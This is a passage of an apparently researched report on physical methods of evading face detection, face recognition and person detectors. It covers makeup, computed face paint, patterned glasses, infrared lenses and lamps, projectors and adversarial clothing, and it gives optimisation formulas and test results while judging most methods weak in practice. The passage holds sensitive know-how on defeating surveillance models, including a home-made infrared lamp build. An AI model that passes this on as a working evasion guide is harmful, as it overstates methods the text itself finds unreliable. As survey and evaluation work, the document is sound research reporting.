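Harvey estimates that security systems dropped the Viola-Jones detector between 2013 and 2016. Neural networks replaced it. The older detector could only compare the brightness of rectangular areas, and it stopped checking a part of the image once that part failed one stage. A neural network can combine many cues, such as the outline of the jaw, an ear, the mouth and the position of the head above the shoulders. Makeup that reverses the contrast around the eyes leaves most of those cues in place.

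Newer detectors have also learned from more varied faces. Viola and Jones trained their detector on upright faces seen from the front. *WIDER FACE* (2015), since used to train many detectors, contains 393,703 marked faces in 32,203 pictures, with extreme poses, exaggerated expressions, heavy obstructions and unusual lighting. A network trained on such faces is less likely to miss one because of a stripe across the nose.

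DIS Magazine reported that the early CV Dazzle looks had passed a test against the software Facebook used at the time. A few years later, *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* (2016) tested example pictures of CV Dazzle on Facebook, and the site found the faces and asked the user to tag them.

Since 2016, Harvey has advised against using the five original looks, and he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the concept "would need to be redesigned to work with new algorithms." Two looks from 2020 were meant to defeat neural networks by disturbing the geometric relationships between parts of the face. Harvey's page lists test results for the first five looks but none for these two. In June 2020, when protesters asked whether CV Dazzle still worked, CV Dazzle (2020) suggested asking instead whether a particular design works against a particular algorithm.

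Some makeup designs still work against some systems. *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024) reports that darkening selected points, such as the brow line and the edges of the mouth and jaw, hid faces from some freely available detectors without a full disguise. Most of the makeup that Petrelli and colleagues tried on themselves in 2021 failed, but one geometric design defeated both of their models. A wearer cannot predict from these isolated successes whether a different design, or the same design on a different face, will work.

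The original style is still popular anyway. Makeup artists taught it at the Glastonbury festival in 2025, according to a Times report cited in *Make-Up Classes to Defeat Automated Facial Recognition*. L.A. Taco's *Can Anti-Surveillance Makeup Protect Protesters from Facial Recognition Software?* describes tutorials that spread online during protests against US immigration raids and concludes that the makeup probably doesn't work.

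### Natural makeup in computed places

If the detector finds a painted face, the paint has to change the embedding to prevent a match. Ordinary makeup barely changes it. *OODFace* (2024), a test of 19 recognition models on altered photographs, added makeup digitally at several strengths. At one of the stronger settings, ArcFace's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.3% and AdaFace's from 95.5% to 95.0%. The worst-affected model lost 4.9 percentage points. An open mouth reduced accuracy more than the makeup did for 18 of the 19 models.

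Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, obtained a much larger effect with everyday colours by computing where to put them. They started with a photograph of the wearer and an older recognition model called FaceNet. To find the areas that mattered most, they used the function

$$L=\max\big(0,\ \|f(x^{a})-f(x^{n})\|^2-\|f(x^{a})-f(x^{p})\|^2+0.8\big)$$

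Here *f* is the model, *x*<sup>a</sup> is the photograph, *x*<sup>p</sup> is another photograph of the wearer and *x*<sup>n</sup> is a photograph of a stranger. *L* falls as the embedding of *x*<sup>a</sup> moves away from that of *x*<sup>p</sup> and towards that of *x*<sup>n</sup>. The researchers turned the gradient of *L* into a heat map showing which parts of the face most influence that movement.

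Someone then used a virtual makeup program to add makeup by hand to the most influential area. The researchers allowed contouring, blush, lipstick, eye shadow and reshaped eyebrows, but no drawn shapes and no colours such as blue or green. They tested the new picture on FaceNet, computed another heat map and repeated the process until FaceNet no longer recognised the face. Finally, a makeup artist copied the result onto the real person.

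Ten men and ten women, aged 20 to 28, each walked down a corridor past two cameras once without makeup, once with randomly placed makeup and once with the computed makeup. The recognition system ran a version of ArcFace, so the makeup had to work against a different model from the one used to compute it. The table shows how often the system recognised the participant, as an average share of the frames with a detected face.

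| | No makeup | Random makeup | Computed makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 42.61% | 31.69% | 0.90% |
| Men | 52.53% | 35.78% | 1.53% |
| All | 47.57% | 33.73% | 1.22% |

The amount of makeup doesn't explain the difference. In the digital versions, the random makeup was slightly stronger on average by a standard measure of colourfulness (2.85 against 2.64).

Results varied around the 1.22% average. When participants wore the computed makeup, the system recognised 12 of the 20 in no frames and the other eight in at least one. To limit false alarms, Guetta and colleagues required seven recognised frames before the system raised an alert. A live system that acts on a single recognised frame would have caught those eight at the same recognition threshold.

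These results are now mainly of historical interest, because ArcFace was the only target and recognition models have improved since 2021. The system also missed participants in more than half of the frames when they wore no makeup, so many of their scores must have been near or below the threshold to begin with.

### Stripes and chevrons on real faces

Guetta's method requires a separate design for each wearer and a professional to apply it. In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues looked for a single pattern that would work on every face and that an amateur could paint. The Luxembourg Army funded the research.

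They limited the search to stripes and chevrons, which are V-shaped bands. A program can describe either pattern by its width *w*, angle *a* and colours *C*. Each band had to be at least a sixteenth of the image's width, because nobody can paint dozens of fine lines accurately. One version of the search kept the colours close to a fixed palette, and the other allowed any colour.

The optimisation works as follows:

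1. The program generates a random pattern.
2. Other software aligns each face in a set of photographs and marks the areas of skin.
3. The program blends the pattern *P* into those areas of the photograph *X* at 40% strength, giving *X′* = 0.6*X* + 0.4*P*.
4. A recognition model computes the embedding *y* of each painted face, and the program compares it with *y*<sub>anchor</sub>, the reference embedding of the same person.
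5. The program changes the width, angle and colours in the direction that lowers the average similarity fastest, then corrects any value outside the allowed range.
6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 up to 500 times, stops early after 100 rounds without improvement, and keeps the pattern that produced the lowest recognition rate.

For a batch of *B* photographs, step 5 is

$$(w,a,C)\ \leftarrow\ (w,a,C)-\eta\,\nabla_{w,a,C}\ \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\cos\big(y^{(b)},\,y^{(b)}_{\text{anchor}}\big)$$

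This is the usual method for making an adversarial pattern, except that the program adjusts a few values instead of the colour of every dot. The result is much easier to paint, but the program has fewer ways to interfere with the model. The best patterns usually had many narrow, diagonal bands, and no particular colour stood out.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues optimised face-paint patterns on four face recognition models and tested them on ten. Seven of the ten were convolutional networks, the type that has dominated face recognition for a decade, and three were transformers, a newer type that relates distant parts of an image more directly. To simulate painted faces, the researchers used ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) to add the patterns to photographs of 32 people. They also used it to regenerate the photographs without a pattern. The models still recognised almost all of these, so the image generator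 alone had not made the faces unrecognisable.

They then painted 20 volunteers of varied ethnic backgrounds. Each posed with a bare face, with a random pattern and with each of two optimised patterns, from five angles and at two distances. People who normally wore glasses posed with and without them, which brought the total to 1,120 photographs.

Accuracy in the following table is the share of same-person comparisons the model got right, so lower figures are better for the wearer. The optimised pattern is the chevron design that did best in the simulation.

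| Model | Type | Simulated paint, optimised | Real paint, random | Real paint, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, trained on VGGFace2 | Convolutional | 0.162 | 0.908 | 0.487 |
| FaceNet, trained on CASIA-WebFace | Convolutional | 0.035 | 0.900 | 0.553 |
| IResNet50, trained on SFace (synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 0.041 | 0.902 | 0.680 |
| IResNet50, trained on IDiff-Face (synthetic faces) | Convolutional | 0.365 | 0.907 | 0.787 |
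| IResNet50 | Convolutional | 0.310 | 0.957 | 0.801 |
| TransFace | Transformer | 0.497 | 0.971 | 0.907 |
| SwinFace | Transformer | 0.487 | 0.985 | 0.941 |
| EdgeFace | Transformer | 0.442 | 0.984 | 0.944 |
| IResNet100 | Convolutional | 0.117 | 0.984 | 0.950 |
| IResNet18 | Convolutional | 0.168 | 0.990 | 0.972 |
| **Average** | | **0.262** | **0.949** | **0.802** |

In the simulation, the chevrons made the models fail in about three-quarters of comparisons. On real faces, the average failure rate with chevrons was only 19.8%, compared with 5.1% for random paint and 0.5% for bare faces, so the optimisation helped. The other optimised pattern, stripes in a restricted range of colours, had a failure rate of 17.2%.

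The average also hides differences between the models. The two FaceNets failed in about half of the comparisons, while all three transformers stayed above 0.90. An operator buying new software is unlikely to choose a model like FaceNet.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues consider their simulation useful for ranking both patterns and models, even though it overstates the effect. Its ranking of the patterns matched the small physical test, but its ranking of the models is less convincing. IResNet100 was among the models most affected by simulated chevrons, with an accuracy of 0.117, but among the least affected by real ones, with an accuracy of 0.950. The smaller IResNet18 had an accuracy of 0.168 with simulated chevrons and 0.972 with real ones. An impressive result on computer-generated pictures of painted faces is therefore weak evidence that the same paint will work on skin, even against the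 same model.

Two researchers from the Luxembourg team took part in further tests at Belgium's Royal Military Academy in April and May 2026. The academy's *Face Camouflage Campaign 2* (2026) records that student volunteers painted their faces in military style, then with stripes and finally however they liked, but it gives no results.

### Why a lower score can still be a match

Paint can lower a similarity score considerably without preventing a match. If *s* is the score that a bare face would have received, δ the amount by which the paint lowers it and τ the threshold, the wearer avoids a match only when

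$$s-\delta<\tau,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta>s-\tau$$

Suppose the match threshold is 0.40 and face paint lowers every score by 0.25. A sharp, well-lit picture that would have scored 0.80 now scores 0.55, which is still a match. A blurred picture taken from above, which might have scored 0.60, now scores 0.35 and is no longer a match.

In their own data, Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the chevrons moved typical scores noticeably closer to the threshold, but many stayed above it. Their photographs gave the models a large margin, because the researchers took all the pictures of each volunteer on the same day, in good and consistent light. The simulation used photographs from a public collection, in which pictures of the same person can come from different occasions. Accuracy was close to 1 in both tests before painting, but accuracy doesn't measure how far above the threshold the scores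 were. Smaller margins in the simulation may explain part of the gap between 0.262 and 0.802. The image generator may also have contributed, since its stripes differed from the originals in width, angle and colour, and it may have altered the painted faces in other ways.

Margins also help explain why Guetta's discreet makeup seems to have worked so much better than bold chevrons. Both studies tested 100-layer networks of closely related design, yet the system in Guetta's corridor recognised people wearing computed makeup in 1.22% of frames, while IResNet100 got 95% of comparisons right on faces painted with chevrons. Guetta's participants were walking, often at an angle to the camera, and even their bare faces frequently scored too low for a match, so the makeup didn't have to lower their scores as much. It was also designed for each individual face, whereas the chevrons had to suit everyone.

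A street camera probably falls between these two tests. It films moving people, often from above, and the software compares them with pictures that may be years old, which makes a match harder. But the camera also records many frames, so paint that defeats recognition in 20% of photographs would still leave a good chance of a match as someone walks past for several seconds.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest that their patterns might work better in searches of very large galleries, such as that of India's Aadhaar identity system. Their reasoning is sound, because an operator has to raise the threshold to keep false alerts rare in a larger gallery, and this narrows the margin by which a correct match exceeds it. Larger galleries also made masks and snoods more effective in tests by Zhang and colleagues and by Petrelli and colleagues.

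How much this would help someone in face paint is unknown, because Borsukiewicz and colleagues didn't run such a search. They only tested ten models on whether two photographs showed the same person. A police watchlist of 10,000 or 20,000 faces is also much smaller than Aadhaar, which covers more than a billion people. And an officer who reviews the candidates may recognise a face despite a few painted stripes.

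Several volunteers also reported that their phones would not unlock while they were wearing an optimised pattern. Borsukiewicz and colleagues think the phones may use a particularly strict threshold, because a false match would let a stranger unlock the phone. That is plausible, but they report no count of the failures and did not run a controlled test. The phones used Apple's Face ID, which works with infrared images and a depth map of the face, so its failures are weak evidence about software that uses ordinary video. Such an observation can still be a useful lead, as it was with Petrelli's dusty goggles.

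### Wearing paint in public

The stripes and chevrons took 5 to 10 minutes to apply, and the three people who painted the volunteers got faster with practice. CV Dazzle took longer. In *Scramble Face Recognition Tech with CV Dazzle Camouflage*, Meyer (2014) describes spending 45 minutes on makeup and hair before a day out in Washington. Natural makeup like Guetta's would be the hardest to do at home, because each wearer needs a computed design and enough skill to copy it accurately.

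Bold paint attracts attention. Meyer concluded that the technique makes its wearer "glaringly obvious to other humans", and One Foot Tsunami's *CV Dazzle* (2014) quotes that line in judging the technique unworkable as protection. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* adds that people remember distinctive faces more easily. A police officer who would ignore a woman with a bare face may watch, photograph or follow her if she has chevrons painted on it. This matters less at a carnival or a protest where many people are painted, though L.A. Taco warns that bright designs can single out their wearers even in a crowd of demonstrators. Guetta's makeup does not draw attention in this way.

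The paint also has to last. The Luxembourg volunteers wore water-based paint and paint sticks for a photography session, and nobody measured the effect after several hours of walking in the heat. Sweat, rain or a hand wiped across the face can blur the edges or remove part of a band. Borsukiewicz and colleagues tested small digital changes to the width, angle and colours of the pattern. These changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for most models, but by an average of 4.3 points for IResNet100 and 3.6 for TransFace. Smudging would often change the pattern more than these edits did. Oil-based makeup resists water better, but L.A. Taco advises against wearing it at protests because tear gas and pepper spray cling to it and become harder to wash off.

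Developers can respond by training their models on painted faces, as they did with masked ones. John Magee, a computer vision researcher at Clark University, told Communications of the ACM that anyone who publishes a successful design also gives developers examples to train on. Erik Learned-Miller of the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, expected developers to retrain their models if many people began to wear such makeup. A universal pattern is especially vulnerable to retraining because every wearer displays the same design. Borsukiewicz and colleagues themselves write that covering the face is usually simpler and gives stronger anonymity.

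A wearer also can't tell whether the paint is working, and may learn that it failed only when an officer stops her. She can test it at home on a free recognition model, but such a test is weak evidence for any adversarial pattern and even weaker for paint, because each application differs slightly and may smudge before she reaches the camera.

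## Glasses, infrared light and projection

Glasses attract less attention than face paint, and they sit over the eyes and the bridge of the nose, the area that mattered most when Petrelli and colleagues tested disguises. Some glasses have an adversarial pattern printed on the frame to change the embedding. Others have lenses coated or tinted to block infrared, which some cameras record but people cannot see. Other devices include glasses and hats with built-in lamps, and projectors that throw a pattern onto the face.

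Most anti-recognition glasses on sale block infrared. They can stop a phone from unlocking, but in a test on five video surveillance systems they did no better than cheap sunglasses.

### Frames with a printed pattern

Wei and colleagues trace physical attacks on face recognition to a pair of printed glasses frames. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues set out to make a disguise that bystanders would take for ordinary glasses, so that the wearer could plausibly blame chance if the software failed.

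They first changed whole faces digitally, by an average of only 1.7 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, and fooled their model every time. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9, which would swamp such small changes. They therefore confined the pattern to the frame, about 6.5% of the face image, and allowed much bolder colours. To find the colours for dodging, their program solved

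$$\min_{r}\ \Big[-\sum_{x\in X}L\big(f(x+r),\,c\big)+\kappa_1\,\mathrm{TV}(r)+\kappa_2\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)\Big]$$

Here *r* is the colouring of the frame, *X* is a set of photographs of the wearer, and *L* rises as the model *f* becomes less confident of the wearer's correct name *c*. The weights κ<sub>1</sub> and κ<sub>2</sub> balance the other two terms. TV is the same smoothness penalty as in the adversarial mask's formula. NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that the printer cannot reproduce. For a dot of colour *q*, it multiplies together the distances from *q* to every colour *p* in a printable set *P*:

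$$\mathrm{NPS}(q)=\prod_{p\in P}|q-p|$$

If the dot matches any printable colour, one of the distances is zero, so the score is also zero. Because real glasses slip, the program also shifted the frame by up to three pixels and tilted it by up to four degrees at every step.

The researchers printed the result on glossy photo paper, for about 22 cents a pair, and stuck it to real frames. Three of them then posed for 30 to 50 photographs per session, with neutral expressions and at a fixed distance from the camera, in a room without outside windows. All three wearers avoided recognition in every photograph when tested against a model that could identify 143 people. Against the other model, which could identify ten, they avoided recognition in 100%, 97% and 80% of photographs.

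The 80% figure is for a man whose first pair of frames failed every time and who needed larger ones, covering 10% of the image. He was the only person who wore glasses in that model's training pictures, and the researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate glasses with him.

These rates are weak evidence of how well the frames would work against a police camera. Sharif and colleagues trained both models themselves and used the models' internal values to compute the frames. The models also had to pick a name from a fixed list, so a wearer succeeded whenever somebody else's name came first. In the team's impersonation tests, one man's frames made a model identify him as the actress Milla Jovovich in 88% of photographs, but in only 48% when the model also had to reach a minimum level of confidence.

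### Printed frames against unknown models

Sharif and colleagues also got a commercial face recognition system to identify one person as another without knowing how it worked internally. Their method needs the system's results for test pictures, which people usually can't get for a street camera. Frames meant for such a camera therefore still have to be designed on a different system, and they may not work on the camera's own.

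Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2019), in *A General Framework for Adversarial Examples with Objectives*, trained a generator on pictures of real glasses, which made the frames less conspicuous and more robust than the original designs. The frames' small area remains a handicap, and Wei and colleagues explain that it led other researchers to use larger patches and stickers, including one stuck to a hat. Borsukiewicz and colleagues, who reviewed this work before designing their face paint, write that both glasses and stickers have proved hard to transfer to real-world conditions.

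An attack on face recognition is also more likely to work if the attacker knows or correctly guesses the type of neural network the system uses. *FACESEC*, a framework for testing such attacks, covered five systems and found that knowing a model's architecture helped an attacker much more than knowing its training data.

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports the most encouraging recent result, using a patch worn on the face. It describes a search method that needs only similarity scores from a substitute model, not access to the model's internal values. In most of the example video frames, the wearer's face scored higher against unrelated people than against the wearer's own record. But the physical tests used a research model, and a patch on the face is conspicuous, so it lacks the main advantage of glasses.

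### Which cameras use infrared

Apple's Face ID projects more than 30,000 infrared dots onto the face, day and night, to build a three-dimensional map. Some Windows computers also use infrared for face login, and Cohen and Sharif note in *Accessorize in the Dark* that infrared face recognition is common in access control, such as at the doors of secure buildings. People usually want these systems to recognise them.

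Many security cameras use infrared too, but only in the dark. By day, a filter in front of the sensor blocks infrared, which would distort the colours. At night, the camera moves the filter aside and switches on an infrared lamp. Glasses with lenses that block infrared therefore have no effect on a daytime recording.

At night the lens can have a strong effect on the area behind it, because the lamp's light must pass through it twice, once on the way to the eye and once on the way back. If a coating lets through a share *T* of the infrared, the camera receives

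$$T^2=0.2^2=0.04$$

of the light it would get from a bare eye, taking the figure of 80% blocked that reviewers give for such coatings. The eyes look about 25 times darker than they otherwise would, close to black. The mouth, jaw and forehead look the same as before, and so does most of the nose.

Ordinary sunglasses hide the eyes from a daytime camera, but Samuelson (2017) quotes Craig Federighi, then Apple's head of software, as saying that most let through enough infrared for Face ID to see the eyes. Clear lenses with an infrared coating leave the eyes visible to a daytime camera, so on a sunny street they may protect the wearer less than dark sunglasses from a drugstore.

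### What the makers claim and what testers found

Zenni Optical, an online retailer, markets a lens coating called ID Guard as "a shield for your face". The coating reflects infrared light and gives the lenses a pink sheen. 404 Media tested the glasses for its article *Zenni’s Anti-Facial Recognition Glasses are Eyewear for Our Paranoid Age*. They prevented Face ID from unlocking an iPhone and blacked out the eyes in infrared photographs, but 404 Media expected that facial recognition could still match a normal daylight photograph of the wearer.

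Doud (2025), writing for the consumer site Techlicious, reports that Zenni originally developed its coating to make glasses more comfortable outdoors, not to protect privacy. Doud also writes that most face recognition uses infrared. This is wrong for surveillance video, and the misconception may explain some of the product's appeal.

Solir Optics, based in New York State, sells sunglasses for $70 to $100 using a lens technology first developed for cannabis growers working under artificial light. PetaPixel's *These ‘Anti-Facial Recognition’ Glasses Block Surveillance Cameras* (2026) quotes Solir's general manager, who calls the glasses "a firewall for your face" and says they can interfere with systems in casinos, concert venues and supermarkets. The article also describes glasses by the designer Kerin Rose Gold, which cost $425 to $725 and have black-and-white patterns inspired by dazzle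 camouflage. It reports no test of either product.

Reflectacles, a smaller brand, makes more careful claims. It says its lenses stop Face ID and infrared iris scans at any hour, but it claims protection from security cameras only for infrared cameras in low light. Some of its frames also have a material that reflects infrared back towards the camera. The glare can hide nearby parts of the face, but the camera's infrared lamp must be close to the camera lens for the reflection to reach it.

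The Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* reports that neither an iPhone nor a colleague's Windows computer recognised its owner when they wore Reflectacles. A home security camera still sent its "human detected" alert, but the alert comes from a person detector, so it doesn't show whether the glasses would have prevented recognition. San Francisco Bay View's *Reflectacles review doubles as a privacy PSA for readers navigating biometric tracking* reports that the glasses worked on the cameras its reviewer tried, but one buyer's trial is weak evidence about surveillance systems in general.

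IPVM, a research group that specialises in security cameras, ran the most relevant test, trying the glasses against five video surveillance systems. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Blocking Glasses* (2026) reports that neither the infrared-blocking glasses nor a $25 pair of ordinary sunglasses defeated any of the five. Biometric Update's *IPVM launches evaluation of facial recognition systems in real world conditions* describes an earlier IPVM evaluation, which compared commercial products from eight suppliers under different lighting and with people wearing accessories.

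CaraComp sells face recognition software, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, and its accounts are not entirely reliable. Its *Anti Facial Recognition Glasses* (2026), published two months earlier, states both that Face ID recognised the wearer and that such glasses can block Face ID. The trials by 404 Media and Mozilla support the claim that they can block it. The result for the five video systems is more credible, because it appears in both of CaraComp's accounts and follows from how daytime cameras work.

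As with face paint, both pairs may have lowered the scores without preventing a match. Even if they did, the buyer would have gained nothing over ordinary sunglasses.

| Product | Maker's claim | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zenni ID Guard | Disrupts infrared tracking; "a shield for your face" | Blocked Face ID and blacked out the eyes in infrared photos (404 Media) |
| Reflectacles | Block Face ID at any hour; hide the eyes from infrared security cameras in low light | Blocked iPhone and Windows face login; did not stop a home camera detecting a person (Mozilla Foundation) |
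| Solir sunglasses | Interfere with some cameras in shops, casinos and venues | No test reported (PetaPixel) |
| Infrared-blocking glasses in IPVM's test | Protection from face recognition | Recognised by all five video systems, as were ordinary sunglasses (CaraComp) |

Blocking Face ID is also easier than it sounds. By default, the phone checks that its owner is looking at it, so hiding the eyes can stop it from unlocking without a passcode, even when the rest of the face would match. A surveillance system can still try to match a face when the eyes are hidden.

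### Lamps on glasses and hats

Lamps on glasses can overwhelm part of a camera's image, rather than just hide what is behind the lenses. Japan's National Institute of Informatics built an early pair with near-infrared lamps and another with reflectors, according to Popular Science's *New Japanese Glasses Block Facial Recognition*. Sharif and colleagues describe such light-emitting glasses as effective against face detection, but conspicuous and hard to explain away.

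Schneier's *Sunglasses that Hide your Face from Cameras* passes on instructions for a home-made version. The builder fixes two small infrared lamps to the front of a pair of sunglasses and runs wires along the arms to lithium batteries. According to the instructions, cameras will record only "a big white blur".

Using a lamp's glare to hide a face from a camera depends on darkness. Direct sunlight gives about 100,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), while a lit street at night may have 20. A camera in the sun therefore has to cut its exposure roughly 5,000-fold, which dims the lamp's glare by the same factor. If the lamp is infrared, the camera's daytime filter removes most of the remaining glare. Visible light passes through the filter, but everyone nearby can see it.

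Batteries limit the lamps as well. Two small infrared lamps in series might draw 100 milliamps. A battery light enough to hide in the arm of a pair of glasses might hold 150 milliamp-hours, which would power them for an hour and a half. Brighter lamps get hot and need a larger battery, usually kept in a pocket or a hat.

Infrared lamps can also harm the eyes, because people do not blink or look away from light that they cannot see. The intensity at a distance *d* from a small lamp is approximately

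$$E=\frac{I}{d^2}$$

where *I* is the lamp's output in a given direction. A lamp with an output of 0.1 watts per steradian (the unit of solid angle) delivers only 0.1 watts per square metre to a person one metre away. If it sits two centimetres from the wearer's eye and points at it, the figure is 250. International guidelines set a limit of 100 for exposures longer than about 17 minutes. Lamps that point outwards are much safer for the wearer than lamps that light the face, though in some places aiming a strong light at a camera may be an offence.

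### Patterns projected onto the face

Unlike a plain lamp, a projector can cast an adversarial pattern onto a face. The recent method ProjAttacker computes a three-dimensional mask and projects it onto the face. It accounts for how a camera changes an image, and Wei and colleagues credit this with recovering much of the effect that earlier patterns lost when a real camera captured them. The operator can also change the pattern without printing anything.

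Daylight is an even greater problem for a projector than for a lamp, because the pattern has to stand out across the whole face. If the surroundings supply *E*<sub>a</sub> lux and the projector adds *E*<sub>p</sub> in the bright parts of the pattern, the ratio between bright and dark parts on evenly coloured skin is

$$C=\frac{E_a+E_p}{E_a}$$

A pocket projector that spreads 50 lumens over an area 20 centimetres square adds 1,250 lux. In an office lit at 500 lux, the bright parts of the projected pattern are 3.5 times as bright as the dark parts. In direct sun they are only about 1% brighter, which is less than the normal variation across a cheek.

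The projector also has to face the wearer and stay aligned as the head turns. Someone sitting at a laptop or standing at a gate with an accomplice can manage this. A pedestrian would have to carry the projector mounted on an arm in front of the face, along with a battery supplying several watts, and would have light shining into both eyes. Other researchers have altered the surrounding lighting instead, which a pedestrian cannot do on a public street.

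Laboratory tests avoid most of these difficulties. In a review of all kinds of physical attacks up to 2024, Wang and colleagues cite 26 studies in which researchers controlled conditions such as lighting, distance and camera position. They cite only four field tests of complete systems, and their examples are systems that a person faces at close range.

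## Patterned clothing

Most adversarial clothing has a pattern meant to defeat person detectors, not face recognition. A person detector finds bodies without identifying them. Shops use person detectors to count visitors, home cameras use them to decide when to send an alert, and tracking systems use them to find the people they follow. If the detector misses a woman in a patterned coat, she may not set off the alert or appear in the count. Face recognition can still match her face, because a face detector usually searches the same frame separately.

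A pattern on the chest also can't change the embedding, because the recognition model processes only a close crop of the face, which excludes the shirt. Some systems, though, may save computing time by looking for faces only inside the boxes a person detector has drawn. If a pattern hides the body from that detector, the system also misses the face, but a passer-by can't tell which kind of system is filming her.

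Researchers have used printed cloth to hide people from person detectors, and in some tests it worked most of the time. Most of these successes were against a detector the researchers had chosen and could study. The cloth worked much less often against other detectors.

### Computing a pattern that hides a body

*Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé, 2019) describes a printed square, about 40 centimetres across, that a person holds in front of the body. It was designed to attack YOLOv2, a fast object detector released in 2016. YOLOv2 divides a picture into cells 32 pixels wide and makes five predictions for each cell, so a picture 416 pixels square produces 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 predictions. Each prediction consists of a box, an objectness score (the probability that the box contains any object) and a score for each class of object, such as person, dog or car.

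A single confident guess is enough to reveal someone. The program therefore concentrates on the highest score left in the picture:

1. It runs YOLOv2 on photographs of pedestrians and notes the box around each person.
2. It pastes the current patch onto each person, after rotating it by up to 20 degrees and randomly changing its size, brightness and contrast.
3. It runs YOLOv2 again on the altered photographs and calculates a total penalty *L*.
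4. It changes the colours of the patch in the direction that lowers *L* fastest, leaves the detector as it is, and starts again from step 2.

The penalty has three parts:

$$L=L_{obj}+\alpha\sum_{k}\min_{c\in C}|p_k-c|+\beta\,\mathrm{TV}(p)$$

*L*<sub>obj</sub> is the highest objectness score in the picture. The sum measures how far each dot *p*<sub>k</sub> is from the nearest colour in *C*, the set of printable colours. TV is the same smoothness penalty as in the adversarial mask's formula, and it helps here because blur and distance degrade smooth patterns less than fine speckle. The weights α and β set how much printability and smoothness count.

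When people in test photographs wore the patch designed to lower the objectness score, YOLOv2 found only 26% of those it had found without it. With a patch of random noise it still found 87%, so covering part of the body explains little of the effect. A patch designed to lower the score for the class "person" was much less effective, and YOLOv2 found 78%. With patches designed to lower the product of the two scores, it found 39%. One of these patches looked like a teddy bear, which is one of the classes YOLOv2 can report. Thys and colleagues point out that such a patch would transfer poorly to a detector not trained on teddy bears.

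These percentages come from tests in which a program pasted patches into photographs. The researchers also printed the patch and filmed people holding it. It seemed to work well when held in the right position, but the researchers gave no success rate. The patch did not work well against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

### The problem of folding cloth

Unlike cardboard, a shirt wrinkles as the wearer moves. *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) reports that Thys's type of patch, printed on a T-shirt, hid the wearer from YOLOv2 in only 18% of video frames.

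To model the folds, they printed a checkerboard on a shirt, filmed people moving in it, and tracked up to 128 corners of the squares from frame to frame. A mathematical tool called a thin plate spline then estimated how far every other point on the cloth had moved. For a point *p* with coordinates φ and ψ, the shift in one direction is

$$\Delta(p)=a_0+a_1\phi+a_2\psi+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i\,U\big(\|\hat p_i-p\|\big),\qquad U(r)=r^2\log r$$

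The first three terms move, stretch or slant the whole sheet. The sum adds a local bend around each tracked corner *p̂*<sub>i</sub>, and the program fits the values *a* and *c* to the filmed movements. The program then computes the pattern by expectation over transformations, including these bends among the random changes. The researchers handled colour separately by printing 960 coloured cells on cloth and learning how each one came out.

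The researchers filmed 24 test videos with a phone. In each, two or three people walked together and one wore the shirt. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the wearer.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Thys's type of patch | 18% | 14% |
| New pattern, without the model of folds | 37% | 26% |
| New pattern, with the model of folds | 57% | 47% |

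Against YOLOv2, the shirt had a success rate of 64% indoors and 47% outdoors. It was effective up to about 4 metres from the camera and within 20 degrees of facing it. At 30 degrees the wearer's body began to hide part of the pattern, and beyond 7 metres the camera could no longer resolve it. The success rate fell to 32% when the wearer sat down.

At a 57% evasion rate, a camera that records 25 frames a second would still detect the wearer in about 11 of them, and tracking software can fill the gaps between detections. Xu and colleagues counted a person as detected only if the detector was at least 70% confident, so an operator who sets a lower threshold would detect the wearer more often.

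Even in simulation, a pattern computed on one of the two detectors, YOLOv2 or Faster R-CNN, worked on the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. Computing a pattern on both at once raised the simulated rates to 53% for YOLOv2 and 47% for Faster R-CNN, but this helps only if the operator uses one of those two detectors.

### Patterns that cover the whole garment

A patch on the chest is hidden from the camera when the wearer turns around. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), a survey, describes an intermediate solution that uses separate patches for the face, arms and legs. Later designs repeat a pattern over the whole garment, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. Many were still designed for a wearer who hardly moves.

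Li, Liang and Xiao (2025) tried to remove that assumption in *UV-Attack*. Their program learns a three-dimensional model of a person from video and can then show that person in new poses. For each pixel, it records which body part is visible and which point on a flat sheet of cloth covers it, much as a sewing pattern relates pieces of fabric to a finished coat. The program can then change the print on the flat sheet and show the result on a running or crouching body without rebuilding the model.

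An image generator, Stable Diffusion, produces the print from a set of starting values *z*, and the program searches for the values that solve

$$\min_{z}\ \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\eta,\tau,b}\big[\mathrm{Conf}(x_{z,\theta,\eta,\tau,b})\big]$$

Here *x* is the finished picture, θ the pose, η the camera's position, τ the lighting and *b* the background. Conf is the detector's confidence in the box that best fits the person. Xu's shirt could handle only the kinds of folds the researchers had filmed, whereas this method also samples poses in which the wearer was never filmed.

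In simulated video, the clothing hid its wearer from FastRCNN, a detector of the same family as Xu's second target, 92.7% of the time, compared with 28.5% for an earlier full-garment pattern. When Li and colleagues had the clothes made and let people move freely, the rates were 85% and 25%. They also tested the new design against YOLOv8, a detector released in 2023, without access to the model's internal values. It hid the wearer only 49.5% of the time, though this was far better than Xu's shirt did against detectors it wasn't designed to fool.

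The physical tests used models built from videos of five people, and small groups have long been a weakness of this research. VentureBeat's *Study finds that few researchers thoroughly test adversarial attacks on surveillance AI* (2020) reports recommendations that researchers vary the height, weight and body shape of their test subjects and include people with mobility aids. This matters more for clothing than for most disguises, because the same print stretches differently on each body and a wheelchair may hide half of it.

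### A shirt that changes when heated

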